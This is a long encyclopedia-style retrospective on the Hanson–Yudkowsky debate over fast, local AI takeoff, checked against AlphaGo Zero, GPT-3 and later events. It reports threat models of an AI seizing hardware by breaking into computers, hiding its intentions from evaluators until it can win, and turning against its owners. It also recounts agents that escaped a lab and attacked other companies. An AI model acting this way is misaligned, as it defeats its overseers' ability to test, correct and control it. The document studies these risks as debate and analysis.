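# Retrospectives on the Hanson–Yudkowsky FOOM debate after deep learning

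## What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, or AI-foom debate, was about how artificial intelligence would surpass human beings. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued from 2008 to 2013 over whether a single AI project could improve its own system so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world. Most of the exchange came before deep learning (the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data) took off around 2012, so later readers have been able to check much of it against events.

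The debate builds on an idea from the mathematician I. J. Good. A machine better than its designers at designing machines would build an even better one, which would do the same, and so on. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which an AI improves AI systems, including itself, and the improved system does the next round better. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

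If takeoff produced one system far stronger than everything else, only its own values would restrain it, which is why Yudkowsky worked on what he called Friendly AI. Hanson expected that if many systems of comparable strength developed together, property law, trade and mutual dependence would keep the peace.

### The record

Hanson and Yudkowsky held their main exchange in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. In June 2011 they debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky argued for the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had. The audience favoured him 45 to 40 beforehand and opposed him 33 to 32 afterwards, when many more people were undecided.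 Hanson remarked that the result probably didn't reflect much on him, since contrarians usually win such votes.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book published by MIRI, collects the blog posts, a transcript of the live debate, Hanson's later essays, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report by Yudkowsky on the dynamics of takeoff.

Hanson wrote in 2008 that he and Yudkowsky agreed machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, though progress so far did not strongly suggest it would arrive in the next few decades. The subject was also a practical matter for Yudkowsky, whose institute was openly seeking money in 2006 to build a self-improving AI itself, as the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn recalls in a 2023 post, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*.

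### Yudkowsky's case for a fast, local takeoff

Yudkowsky stated his claim most plainly on 1 December 2008. He wrote that at some point in the development of AI, a system was likely to "go FOOM", rising from nothing remarkable to "way the hell smarter than anything else around" in "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". It could then quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. Ten days later he wrote that his argument would still hold even if a FOOM took two years.

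Growth is local when the gains stay inside one project, and global when many firms and systems share in it by trading with and copying one another. Yudkowsky observed that most critics objected to the word "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local". Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would jump without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

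The argument starts from Yudkowsky's view that little separated the AI of the time from human-level AI. At Jane Street he pointed out that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, most of it probably junk, and that some thirty thousand genes have to specify the whole body, including the brain. He argued that a genome this small could hardly contain a thousand separate deep principles. He compared what cognitive scientists already understood with what they did not, and guessed that "probably about ten more insights" were needed, each about the size of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. He admitted that this guess was more intuition than measurement.

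Yudkowsky held that intelligence lies in being able to learn many things, and that this ability depends mostly on architecture, the basic design of a mind. Hanson used the word "content" for the knowledge, skills and practices a mind accumulates. Yudkowsky thought a well-designed mind would need less data than a human and less compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. He suspected that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008, maybe even 1996. A small team with the right insights about architecture would then not need a large industry around it. He described this picture with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement".

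Yudkowsky's basement scenario depends on recursion. Natural selection built the human brain, and human brains built science and technology, but science and technology have not yet redesigned the brain. An AI could redesign itself. Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that stores its memories with some algorithm X and is asked to write a better one. To the program, this is an ordinary task, like writing a chess player. But if it succeeds, it can install the new algorithm in itself and think better when it takes on the next task.

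Yudkowsky used a bond to illustrate how feedback speeds up growth. An investor who spends the interest receives $10 a year, so the total received after t years is y = mt. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, growth is proportional to the amount already held, dy/dt = my, and the total grows exponentially. It seemed to him that human technology already grew roughly exponentially while human brains stayed the same, so growth that also improved the brains should be faster than exponential. In one toy model, computing power grows as y = e^t while humans do the research, so its rate of growth is also e^t. If the researchers instead run on the computers they are improving, the rate becomes dy/dt = e^y. The solution, y = −ln(C − t), reaches infinity at the finite time C. Yudkowsky did not take the infinity literally, and he doubted that any equation could describe the real path.

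Yudkowsky did not think every self-improving program would take off. Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, had modified some of its own rules of thumb, improved for a while and then stalled. Yudkowsky explained the difference by comparing self-improvement to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's pile reached the point where each fission caused, on average, 1.0006 further fissions, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, the reaction would have died away. Yudkowsky argued that an AI would similarly stall if each improvement led to slightly less than one further improvement, and take off if each led to slightly more than one. An AI close to this threshold might also cross it by getting more hardware, whether by renting computers or breaking into them. He thought it very unlikely that diminishing returns would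 be just strong enough to produce smooth improvement at a pace humans could follow.

Yudkowsky thought the gains would stay local because AIs would have difficulty sharing them. The AI projects he saw in 2008 had incompatible designs and took almost no ready-made knowledge from one another. Even two AIs built on the same code, if each saw an apple and formed its own concept of it, would have thoughts "effectively written in a different language". He argued that an AI could change its own source code more easily than it could sell the change to an AI running on different code. AIs sophisticated enough to trade such improvements would already be able to do AI theory, and he expected the takeoff to have begun somewhere by then.

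### The chimpanzee argument

Yudkowsky cited chimpanzees as evidence that modest changes in design can have enormous effects. Chimpanzees share about 95% of human DNA, and their lineage split from the human one only a few million years ago. Their brains have about a quarter of the volume of human brains, but four chimpanzees together cannot match the intelligence of one human.

Yudkowsky took several lessons from human evolution. Under roughly constant selection pressure and without insight, evolution reached the human level without each step taking far longer than the last. Returns to better brain design therefore did not seem to diminish along the way, and he saw no reason why they should start to at the human level in particular. He also thought ability might leap once the last piece of a general intelligence falls into place, but he called this only a light suggestion, since a few million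 years leaves room for a long series of ordinary improvements. Finally, humans kept the gains from their intelligence and chimpanzees did not share in them. In a dialogue he set at the dawn of humanity, a sceptic insists that chimpanzees will share in the benefits because, being 95% the same, they will be 95% as good at trading ideas.

Hanson explained the same history differently. He argued that useful genes hardly cross between species, so chimpanzees could not acquire the ones early humans had evolved. Among humans, inventions spread by imitation and talk, which has limited the lead of whoever had them first. In 2011 he added that the key human advantage was culture, which helps a species little until it has enough to support culture (language, free hands, a wide range) and a great deal afterwards. On this view, human dominance does not require a large advantage in architecture.

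### Hanson's case for shared growth

Hanson opened the 2008 exchange with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to keep improving a set of tools for making tools, in private, until it can burst out and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, led a skilled team on that plan, and in 1968 showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team displaced almost nothing. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that the project had not been recursive enough to count, because a mouse doesn't change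 its user's brain.

Hanson thought minds are like cities. New York is enormously valuable because of how countless details fit together, and nobody has a theory of cities that would let them build a far better one from scratch. For the same reason, he thought content mattered more than architecture. A new AI would have to inherit the vast stock of knowledge that people carry in their heads. He called the idea that raw data and the right mathematical design would be enough "pure fantasy". This was also why he praised Cyc, Lenat's later project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand.

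Hanson did not expect the incompatible AI designs of 2008 to last. He argued that new technologies tend to appear in many styles and then converge, and that commercial developers work much harder than academic visionaries to match standards and share parts. If AI firms built on common designs, improvements would spread from one firm to the next and no project could get far ahead.

The two also disagreed about the size of the leap. Hanson calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness and giving it just enough power to find the next, would multiply its ability about a million times. He thought this was far too little, because going from unimportant to world-conquering seemed to him to take twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky answered that he was not claiming all of that would happen in a week. He pictured humans working for some years to bring the AI to the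 critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and then improve further.

Hanson thought economic growth could speed up suddenly. He counted three times in the last two million years or so when it had, with the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. He thought another speed-up might come within a century, and that machine intelligence was a strong candidate to cause it. He suggested a transition of several years, after which the world economy would grow 100 to 1,000 times faster, doubling every week to month instead of about every sixteen years, as it did then. But he expected economies everywhere to speed up together. At each earlier transition the gains had spread more evenly than at the one before. Humans displaced their rivals outright, whereas farming spread about half by conquest and half because neighbours copied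 it, and the first industrial regions still needed one another.

Hanson's most developed scenario involved ems, or whole-brain emulations, which are software reproductions of particular human brains made from scans. He thought ems somewhat likelier than hand-coded AI to come first, since reasonable projections put them two to six decades away. He expected dozens of groups to try once a long-shot attempt cost less than a billion dollars. The first success would attract huge investment, and the leader could hardly be much more than a year ahead. Most of the later fall in costs would come from many small savings, and the winner might make trillions of dollars without ruling anyone.

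Shulman disputed even this, arguing that the first project with cheap ems could make millions of copies of a few loyal experts, run them at high speed and have them improve ems before a rival caught up. Hanson doubted that the copies would stay so loyal, and argued that getting rich from ems does not in itself make a firm better at inventing cheaper ones.

### How to reason about something new

The posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book show that a disagreement about method underlay their other disagreements. Hanson thought people should rely on abstractions (concepts and models that leave out some detail) that had already worked on familiar cases. To analyze a broad rise in the world's capacities, he used the economics of growth. Economists had seen many loops in which one improvement speeds up another, and the combined effect was nearly always steady exponential growth. He said anyone can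 make a model grow to infinity by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out whatever slows them down. He granted that an AI's ability to redesign itself would be a new factor, but dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years, and overall growth had jumped only three times. He still gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series of growth spurts he had described would fail to continue roughly as before.

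Yudkowsky answered that a trend is a reliable guide only while the causes behind it stay the same. Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, had held while human engineers did the work at human speed. If the engineers thought a million times faster, the old curve would no longer be a guide, even if nobody could draw the new one. He called his alternative the weak inside view, which meant working out the causes and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions where the support was strongly on one side. He was willing to say "things should speed up here" but not to give a doubling time. His precedent was the first molecule to copy itself, which nobody could have foreseen by extrapolating from the billions of years before it. He complained that Hanson's models filled the future with black boxes that behaved like cheaper humans, and left out what would happen when somebody opened the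 box and enlarged or sped up the mind inside.

Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was also using abstractions, but his own ones, which no wider community had tested. Yudkowsky thought testing abstractions against the past settled less than Hanson believed, because many different abstractions fit the same history.

### The main claim and the side predictions

Both men also took positions on many smaller questions. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* treats these as incidental predictions, about things that could happen or become much clearer before any superintelligence exists. They cover whether ems would come before AI, whether AI systems could pass on what they had learned, whether one project's improvements would help another's, and whether progress would come mainly from better algorithms or more compute. The main claim, which is separate, is that one system would improve itself and quickly go from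 ordinary ability to far beyond everything else in the world.

The two disagreements are only loosely linked. If AI systems can easily share designs and content, Yudkowsky loses one of his reasons for expecting local growth. But he also argued that even a shared FOOM would leave humans behind, since nobody can install the improvements in a biological brain. If AI arrives before ems, Hanson's preferred scenario fails, but his argument that innovations are small and information leaks does not depend on that scenario.

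Yudkowsky listed outcomes that should not happen if he was right about the main claim. One was a self-improving AI that climbs to the level of a very smart human and then stops. Another was an AI that its programmers push to the human level and somewhat beyond, and that keeps getting smarter smoothly, with no explosion. He allowed that programmers might push a system smoothly as far as average human ability, but he thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree.

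## How each debater reads the evidence

Yudkowsky and Hanson have both returned to the debate when new AI systems drew attention. Yudkowsky thinks events have gone even further against Hanson's position than Yudkowsky had argued they would. Hanson thinks the same events are weak evidence against FOOM.

### AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that progress in Go confirmed his predictions from the debate, and Hanson disagreed. They resumed the argument in October 2017, when DeepMind published a stronger program, AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky set out his case at length in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*.

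The earlier AlphaGo had one neural network that predicted good moves and another that judged positions, and it combined them with a search that played out possible continuations. It had also learned from the games of human experts. AlphaGo Zero had a single network and used no hand-written features or human games. It played against itself and adjusted its network towards the moves that won. It reached a superhuman level after three days of self-play and became the strongest version of AlphaGo so far.

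Yudkowsky's first argument was that AlphaGo Zero's success counted against the importance of accumulated human knowledge. As he understood Hanson, this knowledge was supposed to matter more than architecture, and the need for it was supposed to keep AI from gaining quickly in many fields at once. Go had a large store of such knowledge, including standard opening sequences worked out over centuries and experts who taught children from an early age. DeepMind discarded all of it and got a better player. He thought this supported his earlier view that "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap".

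Hanson replied that computer science had long produced simple, general tools with superhuman performance. Computers sort lists far better than people do, and linear regression, a standard statistical method, makes better predictions than people can. He counted AlphaGo Zero as a new tool of this kind. He agreed that architecture can matter a lot in a single simple tool. But most practical problems need complicated combinations of tools, and in his experience the main difficulty is then managing the complexity. He had never claimed that people had already found all the simple general tools, so he didn't see why finding one more should count for much.

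One reader objected that AlphaGo Zero was more than one extra tool, because its design made unnecessary some of the complicated, game-specific detail that earlier programs had relied on. If the same thing kept happening in broader systems, Hanson's argument from complexity would weaken. Hanson said the best evidence would be the actual complexity of strong, broad systems, of which the human brain was arguably the only example. Another reader, who leaned towards Hanson, named two findings that would change that: a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform, and a long record of AI systems growing more capable without growing more complex.

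Yudkowsky's second inference concerned whether a single laboratory could get far ahead. He understood Hanson to hold that none should, because adapting AI to a new field takes many components that other firms have built. AlphaGo Zero was much simpler than a system assembled from many such components. Yudkowsky wrote that if nobody else could build it, the reason was either Google's own specialised chips or DeepMind's skill at using ideas that were already public.

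Hanson had answered this point in 2016 by comparing firms with nations. A small, secretive team can make a big jump in one product. A nation contains so many products that a single innovation hardly changes its growth, and a nation that stopped exchanging ideas with others would hurt itself badly. A Go program has the scope of a product. Because an AI able to do nearly all the mental work in an economy would have the scope of a nation, Hanson expected it to come from a great many teams that shared their work, with none very far ahead.

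Hanson said he might change his mind about FOOM if someone assembled a data set of software projects and showed that some class of AI programs makes unusually large and general gains. Researchers could then use those statistics to estimate the chance that one small team could end up with a big share of all AI power. Hanson did not put that chance at zero, but he complained that FOOM had received too much attention relative to its importance.

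Yudkowsky's last inference was about speed. Within two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that their developers were losing interest in the game. They had done it without self-improvement, on which he had rested most of his 2008 argument. He concluded that better and simpler architecture could by itself produce something that looked like FOOM. He also admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo, and that he had lost money betting against the speed of its gains.

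Hanson thought this was the wrong measure, because AI had often improved rapidly in narrow fields. For him, the debate was about how fast one system's abilities could grow compared with those of the rest of the world, over a range of tasks about as broad as the economy. He thought progress averaged over all fields had been slow, and he had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates.

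Yudkowsky had expected the objection that Go is a special case because its rules are complete and a program can practise against itself without limit. He replied that human players had the same rules and still needed centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. He argued that to keep expecting slow progress, Hanson's side would have to assume that the facts that matter in the wider world are very hard to learn from experience, even for a very fast AI, and that AIs cannot quickly absorb what people have already found out. He proposed writing these assumptions down and watching for evidence against them.

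### GPT-3 and the "Eliezer side"

Large language models soon provided some evidence on the second part of that assumption, since they learn from what people have written. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It could translate, answer questions and write simple programs without a separate design for each task. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it depended on an enormous quantity of human writing, which helps Hanson's case.

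The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, quotes Yudkowsky as saying in 2021 that "Robin did not think something like GPT-3 should exist", because Hanson expected AI to need separate training in many fields, with little transfer between them. Yudkowsky added that "reality was far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer on the Eliezer-Robin axis", meaning that the outcome was even further from Hanson's view than his own view was. GPT-3 had a simpler architecture than Yudkowsky had thought necessary, and what it learned carried over to more tasks than he had expected.

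He supported this with a memory of telling Hanson during the debate that people have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and yet they design cars. His point was that a general ability can handle tasks for which nothing in the brain is specialised. 1a3orn looked for this argument in the text of the debate and did not find it when preparing *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which on balance gives Hanson a slight edge on the side predictions. Yudkowsky may have made the argument elsewhere. The debate does include his argument that the human genome is too small to hold a thousand separate principles of intelligence, which supports a similar conclusion. But the memory is weak evidence that he predicted anything like GPT-3.

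Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), pressed Yudkowsky on the same weakness in 2021. Yudkowsky had said that people who accepted Hanson's arguments in 2008 were caught unprepared by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Christiano, who like Hanson expected AI to progress gradually, answered that if Yudkowsky was right, the two outlooks must lead to different forecasts. He offered to bet on almost anything, and suggested measures such as test scores, investment in AI, and income from machine translation or self-driving cars. He granted that some observations favoured Yudkowsky, such as papers reporting surprisingly large gains, but he saw more that went against him.

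Yudkowsky replied that the two of them would probably forecast the next few years similarly, by extending straight lines. He expected business as usual until the world abruptly started to end. He thought the Go programs really had surprised gradualists, and that people can always find a smooth trend once they know the outcome. He claimed to have done better than Hanson, but he credited others with bold and correct predictions about deep learning. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had foreseen that it would work and could master Go, and Dario Amodei had foreseen that simply making networks bigger would lead to GPT-3.

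GPT-3 can be further from Hanson's expectations than from Yudkowsky's and still give little support to Yudkowsky's explanation of how AI would advance. In 2008, Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights and then a loop of self-improvement. But GPT-3 came mostly from scaling, which means training a model with more compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) while changing its design little.

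### Yudkowsky's concession

Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2021 that he had been very unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needed before it began to generalise, and by how fast such systems improved with more compute. By then he could imagine developers scaling a system to somewhat above human level without recursive self-improvement or the other mechanisms he had argued for in the debate.

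Yudkowsky concluded that AI abilities might grow fast well before any FOOM began, and that it was more plausible than he had thought that the world would spend a while with AI that was impressive but not superintelligent. He wasn't sure this would help anyone. Such a smooth rise in abilities would also count somewhat against his theory, by the test he had set himself in 2008.

Yudkowsky did not give up the main claim. In September 2021 he described an AI's path to superintelligence as a slide, an edge and a fall, building on an image he had discussed with Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds work on AI risk. On the slide, developers make a system more capable by scaling it. At the edge, it becomes able to improve itself without them, and the fall is the FOOM. Yudkowsky said his theory put no firm limit on how long the slide would last, but strongly implied that a system that slid far enough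 would go over the edge.

Yudkowsky used the mathematician John von Neumann to set a rough threshold for a FOOM. He thought a von Neumann who could think at high speed, read his own source code and try out altered copies of himself could very likely start one. He was confident that an AI well above that level could, and less sure about anything below it, though he thought a system in some ways less intelligent than people might also manage it. He also expected the methods that scale most easily to reach interesting abilities first, so the most advanced systems would be the easiest for developers to push past the threshold.

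This version fits the history of language models better than the "brain in a box in a basement" does, but it is harder to test because a long period of steady scaling is now compatible with the theory, as long as no system has reached the edge. The theory still predicts, as it did in 2008, that an AI well beyond the human level should not keep improving smoothly without an explosion.

### Hanson on the same systems

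Hanson had less to concede because he had never treated the success of one kind of program as a test of his view. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he told the research group AI Impacts in September 2019 that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later and resources spent now would not be available then.

In May 2022, after some readers urged him to reconsider, Hanson assessed the new language and image models in *Foom Update*. He agreed that they did impressively well on an impressively wide range of tasks, with fairly simple architectures, enormous numbers of parameters and very large data sets, but said they were still far from replacing people in any substantial share of their work.

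Hanson then compared the new models with the FOOM scenario, in which an AI has general values that drive it to act in the world, and those values change unpredictably when it rewrites itself. The models' values had remained very simple and quite separate from the rest of the system, and the models had done "basically zero" self-reflection or self-improvement. He concluded that progress was not taking the form the scenario requires.

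Hanson and Yudkowsky described the facts about self-improvement in the same way. Yudkowsky took them to mean that AI could get a long way before self-improvement began, and that self-improvement would then add to that progress. Hanson took them as a reason to doubt that self-improvement would be the way to very advanced AI at all. The disagreement could not be settled with the facts available in 2022, because the systems both men were describing were not yet able to attempt self-improvement.

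A reader of *Foom Update* suggested a third possibility, a FOOM with human help. On this view, AI researchers were already part of an improvement loop in which each advance made the next one easier, because they now had modular kits, plentiful data and quick tests.

Hanson also noted that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best, which he took as weak evidence against the kind of local growth that would leave one system vastly ahead. He conceded that the new models suggested architecture substantially influences performance, though not obviously more than in most earlier AI systems. In 2008 he had put far more weight on content. He said little about ems, his preferred route to machine intelligence, except that the new models did not tell him much about whether ems or very advanced AI would come first.

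Hanson called all this weak evidence because he still thought AI with greater and broader abilities than a person's was a long way off. He said that FOOM looked unlikely and that recent events had not made it look more likely, but he did not call it impossible.

### Hanson after ChatGPT

Hanson restated his position in March 2023, after ChatGPT had alarmed many people. He forecast that sometime in the next few centuries the world economy would probably enter a transition lasting about a decade, after which it might double every few months or faster. A further transition to even faster growth might follow within a year or two. He thought AI was the most likely cause, whether as ems or in some less human form. As support, he pointed out that a fully automated factory could already double in a few months, and that algorithms had improved nearly as fast as hardware.

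As in 2008, Hanson expected many ventures to share this growth, and his confidence about human safety depended on it. The leaders of firms and governments already benefit themselves at the expense of the people they are supposed to serve, but competition keeps the losses tolerable. Hanson thought people could bear losses two or even four times as large if AIs ran most ventures. A venture would occasionally suffer the equivalent of a coup, but humanity as a whole would still do well if each venture was a small part of the world.

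He then listed what a FOOM would need. A small venture would have to stumble on one extremely potent innovation and keep every rival from using it while its own system grew. The system would have to become far more intelligent in almost every important area, become very good at coordinating its own enormous operations, and have its own plans and goals. For the outcome to be a catastrophe, a system that had behaved well in thorough testing would have to turn against its owners' goals too quickly or secretly for them to stop it.

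Hanson accepted that all this was logically possible. He objected to the high probability some people gave it, because it was so far from past experience. The three earlier growth spurts may each have come from a single underlying innovation, but those were the biggest in human history, and each time large parts of the world grew together. A decade-long transition would also leave plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal problems.

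Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he expected a capable enough AI to work out how its operators were judging it and hide its intentions until it was almost certain to win. The operators would see the warning signs disappear and conclude that their training had worked. If he is right, a slow transition gives less protection than Hanson supposed, because more time for testing is of little use against a system that can pass the tests while hiding its intentions.

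On 7 March Hanson added a reply to people who argued that a model trained to predict text could match or exceed human performance with enough data and hardware, and that the same method could also cover actions. Hanson answered that such a model still could not rapidly FOOM. It would need to be highly competent at designing and testing alternative AI architectures even to try, and it might still fail. This condition is easier for outsiders to check than any other he set.

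Hanson and Yudkowsky also define a bad outcome differently. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* put Hanson's probability of doom from AI below 1% and Yudkowsky's above 99%. According to another comment, these figures are not directly comparable because Yudkowsky would count even Hanson's optimistic future as doom.

### Later statements

Yudkowsky still uses Go as evidence. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, is an introduction to the danger of extinction from AI. It argues that AI of human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. It points out that Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year, and it again cites AlphaGo Zero's three days of training. Hanson's 2017 objection applies here too, since Go is a narrow field. Language models have improved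 more unevenly, and have spent years better than most people at some tasks and worse at others.

On 16 September 2026, Yudkowsky marked the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares (So8res). In a post of the same name, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount how AI agents took over software tasks that last hours, and how Anthropic's model Mythos proved able to hack at the level of a nation state. They also describe agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and were attacking other companies by July. These events support Yudkowsky's fear that developers will lose control of their systems, but they are weaker evidence for a local FOOM because they unfolded over months and involved more than one leading developer.

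Hanson was still writing about AI risk in the spring of 2023. By the autumn of 2026 he wrote mainly about how cultures and their morals drift, although he also published a post called *Don't Other AIs* on 25 September (Hanson 2026). His detailed assessments of FOOM from 2022 and 2023 are best read as views of that time, because he formed them before AI did much AI research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI's work on AI research is already dramatically speeding up progress at the frontier.

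## The 2023 scorecard and the replies to it

Hanson and Yudkowsky each chose the evidence they thought mattered most. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 1a3orn tried to avoid this by scoring one fixed document, the roughly 700-page book of the debate. The post covers only predictions for which strong evidence had arrived since 2008, most of which come up more than once in the book. For each prediction, 1a3orn asked whether events would have surprised someone who believed Hanson more than someone who believed Yudkowsky, or the reverse. 1a3orn had skimmed some passages, such as those on the origin of life, and thought the most likely serious mistake was missing a major statement.

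| Question | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising route to machine intelligence? | Yudkowsky was right to say no |
| Will AI come before ems? | Yudkowsky's yes looks better |
| Can AI systems easily exchange what they have learned? | Hanson was right to say yes |
| Do improvements in one AI project help others much? | Hanson was right to say yes |
| Do algorithms matter much more than compute? | Hanson was right to doubt it |
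| Does human content matter little, given the right architecture? | Too unclear to call |
| Will progress come from a few big insights? | Depends on the reading |

### Cyc and ems

Cyc stores knowledge as relations between symbols. For example, it records that Bob works as an engineer by linking a symbol for Bob to a symbol for engineer, and a program draws conclusions from millions of such entries. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import this database if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought.

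Yudkowsky suggested replacing all the English names in an AI system with random strings, to see what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as before. Cyc might still be able to count and check some simple axioms, but he thought it would contain no knowledge of the real world.

1a3orn found this prediction easy to judge, since modern AI systems don't need Cyc's knowledge and far exceed its abilities. By 2011, Hanson had acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind. Cyc still has customers, who can audit its reasoning in a way they can't with neural networks, but 1a3orn did not think this made the prediction right.

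Hanson also made a more exact forecast about Cyc, one of the easiest predictions in the debate to check. It came up a year before the scorecard, after Jotto999 (2022) complained in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* about the credit Yudkowsky was claiming for his foresight. A commenter, Zack_M_Davis, recalled that Hanson had expected AIs to be able to use Cyc's database well before they could use ordinary human writing. Language models learned from ordinary writing first.

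AI had advanced a great deal by 2023, while ems looked as distant as in 2008. 1a3orn counted this as only a small point for Yudkowsky, because both men had given very wide ranges for when machine intelligence would arrive. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the later dispute between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, also favors Yudkowsky on ems because machine learning progressed faster.

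### Sharing between AI systems

The most disputed verdict is about the exchange of learned content between AIs. Yudkowsky had thought this would be hard even for AIs with the same design. He expected it to get harder as AIs grew more sophisticated, and doubted that it would get easier again before takeoff.

1a3orn scored this question in Hanson's favor. AI designs had converged on neural networks, and largely on the transformer, the design behind GPT-3. Engineers routinely took the internal representations a network had learned on one task and used them for another. They could adapt a language model to handle images, or average the weights of two image generators that had started as the same model and get a working mixture of the two. 1a3orn granted that people were making these exchanges, because the AIs of 2023 were not independent enough to do it themselves.

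Several commenters on the post were surprised by this verdict. One thought that two language models could hardly exchange knowledge except by training one on the other's output, and that averaging worked only for image generators. Another argued that developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything, which Yudkowsky's view would suggest but which would be very surprising if Hanson were right.

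A third commenter cited research in which averaging also worked for language models, provided they had the same starting weights and early training. The first commenter replied that this condition rules out sharing between most large language models, since different developers train them separately.

Other methods don't need a shared starting point. In distillation, developers train one model to imitate another's outputs. By 2023 hobbyists were using text generated by GPT-4 to pass some of its knowledge and behaviour to versions of LLaMA, a smaller model from Meta. Developers can also stitch two finished networks together by training a small connection that feeds one's internal states into the other. One participant suggested that people had rarely done this with language models because the models had all been trained on much the same text and had little to gain.

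Retraining was still under discussion two years later. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software* (2025) examines whether the time it takes to train each new model would stop or slow an acceleration driven by AI that does AI research. If it would, the need to retrain, which supports Yudkowsky on sharing, also counts against him on speed.

The verdict depends on what counts as sharing. Yudkowsky was talking about a mind's internal concepts, which had proved hard to move between separately trained language models. He did better on that narrow claim than 1a3orn gave him credit for. Hanson's argument for shared growth requires only that one firm's gains reach other firms somehow, and firms can get those gains cheaply by training on another model's output.

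1a3orn found it easier to answer the related question of whether improvements carry over between projects. A better transformer helps with speech, language and images, and progress in one laboratory helps others so readily that many people worried about AI risk wanted research to be secret. In 2011 Yudkowsky had already conceded that chess programs had benefited from shared techniques. But his original claim was partly about changes an AI makes to its own code, and the evidence here comes from human researchers who publish their work. This evidence shows that AI designs became compatible, as Hanson predicted, but not that a firm with a self-improving AI would share the improvements.

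### Compute and algorithms

Hanson may have been most clearly right about hardware. In 2011 he wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously". 1a3orn thought this described the start of deep learning almost exactly. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started it in 2012, used existing techniques. Its makers ran them on graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network than before in about a week.

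Yudkowsky, by contrast, had suggested that a desktop computer from 2008 might be enough to run a mind of roughly human ability, and that a superintelligence could probably design such a mind to run on something substantially smaller. He allowed that a large agency might build an AI with enormous amounts of hardware, but he expected AI to depend mostly on algorithms.

One commenter objected with a thought experiment. If researchers in 2008 had received modern AI chips, they might eventually have invented transformers and the many adjustments that make them work. If they had instead received *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and other recent papers, they might have made rapid progress on the hardware they already had. 1a3orn agreed that the papers would probably be more useful, but asked what important AI system had ever worked without a great deal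 of compute.

One commenter argued that better algorithms contribute more in any given period than falling hardware prices do. The reply was that this leaves out the growth in spending. Between 2012 and 2020, on one measure, better algorithms cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44. Hardware prices probably fell by less than that. But spending on a training run rose from a few dollars to tens of thousands, so the compute in a run grew more than 10,000-fold. That is about 1.6 orders of magnitude from algorithms and at least 4 from compute, so algorithms account for less than 30% of the combined gain.

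That share is uncertain. One participant thought the factor of 44 measured a narrow improvement that is weak evidence about software in general. Another cited estimates for computer vision in which compute grew by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, while the compute needed for a given result fell by between 0.1 and 1.0 orders of magnitude a year. By the same arithmetic, algorithms would account for between 14% and 63% of the progress. Even the top of that range is well short of the dominance Yudkowsky expected.

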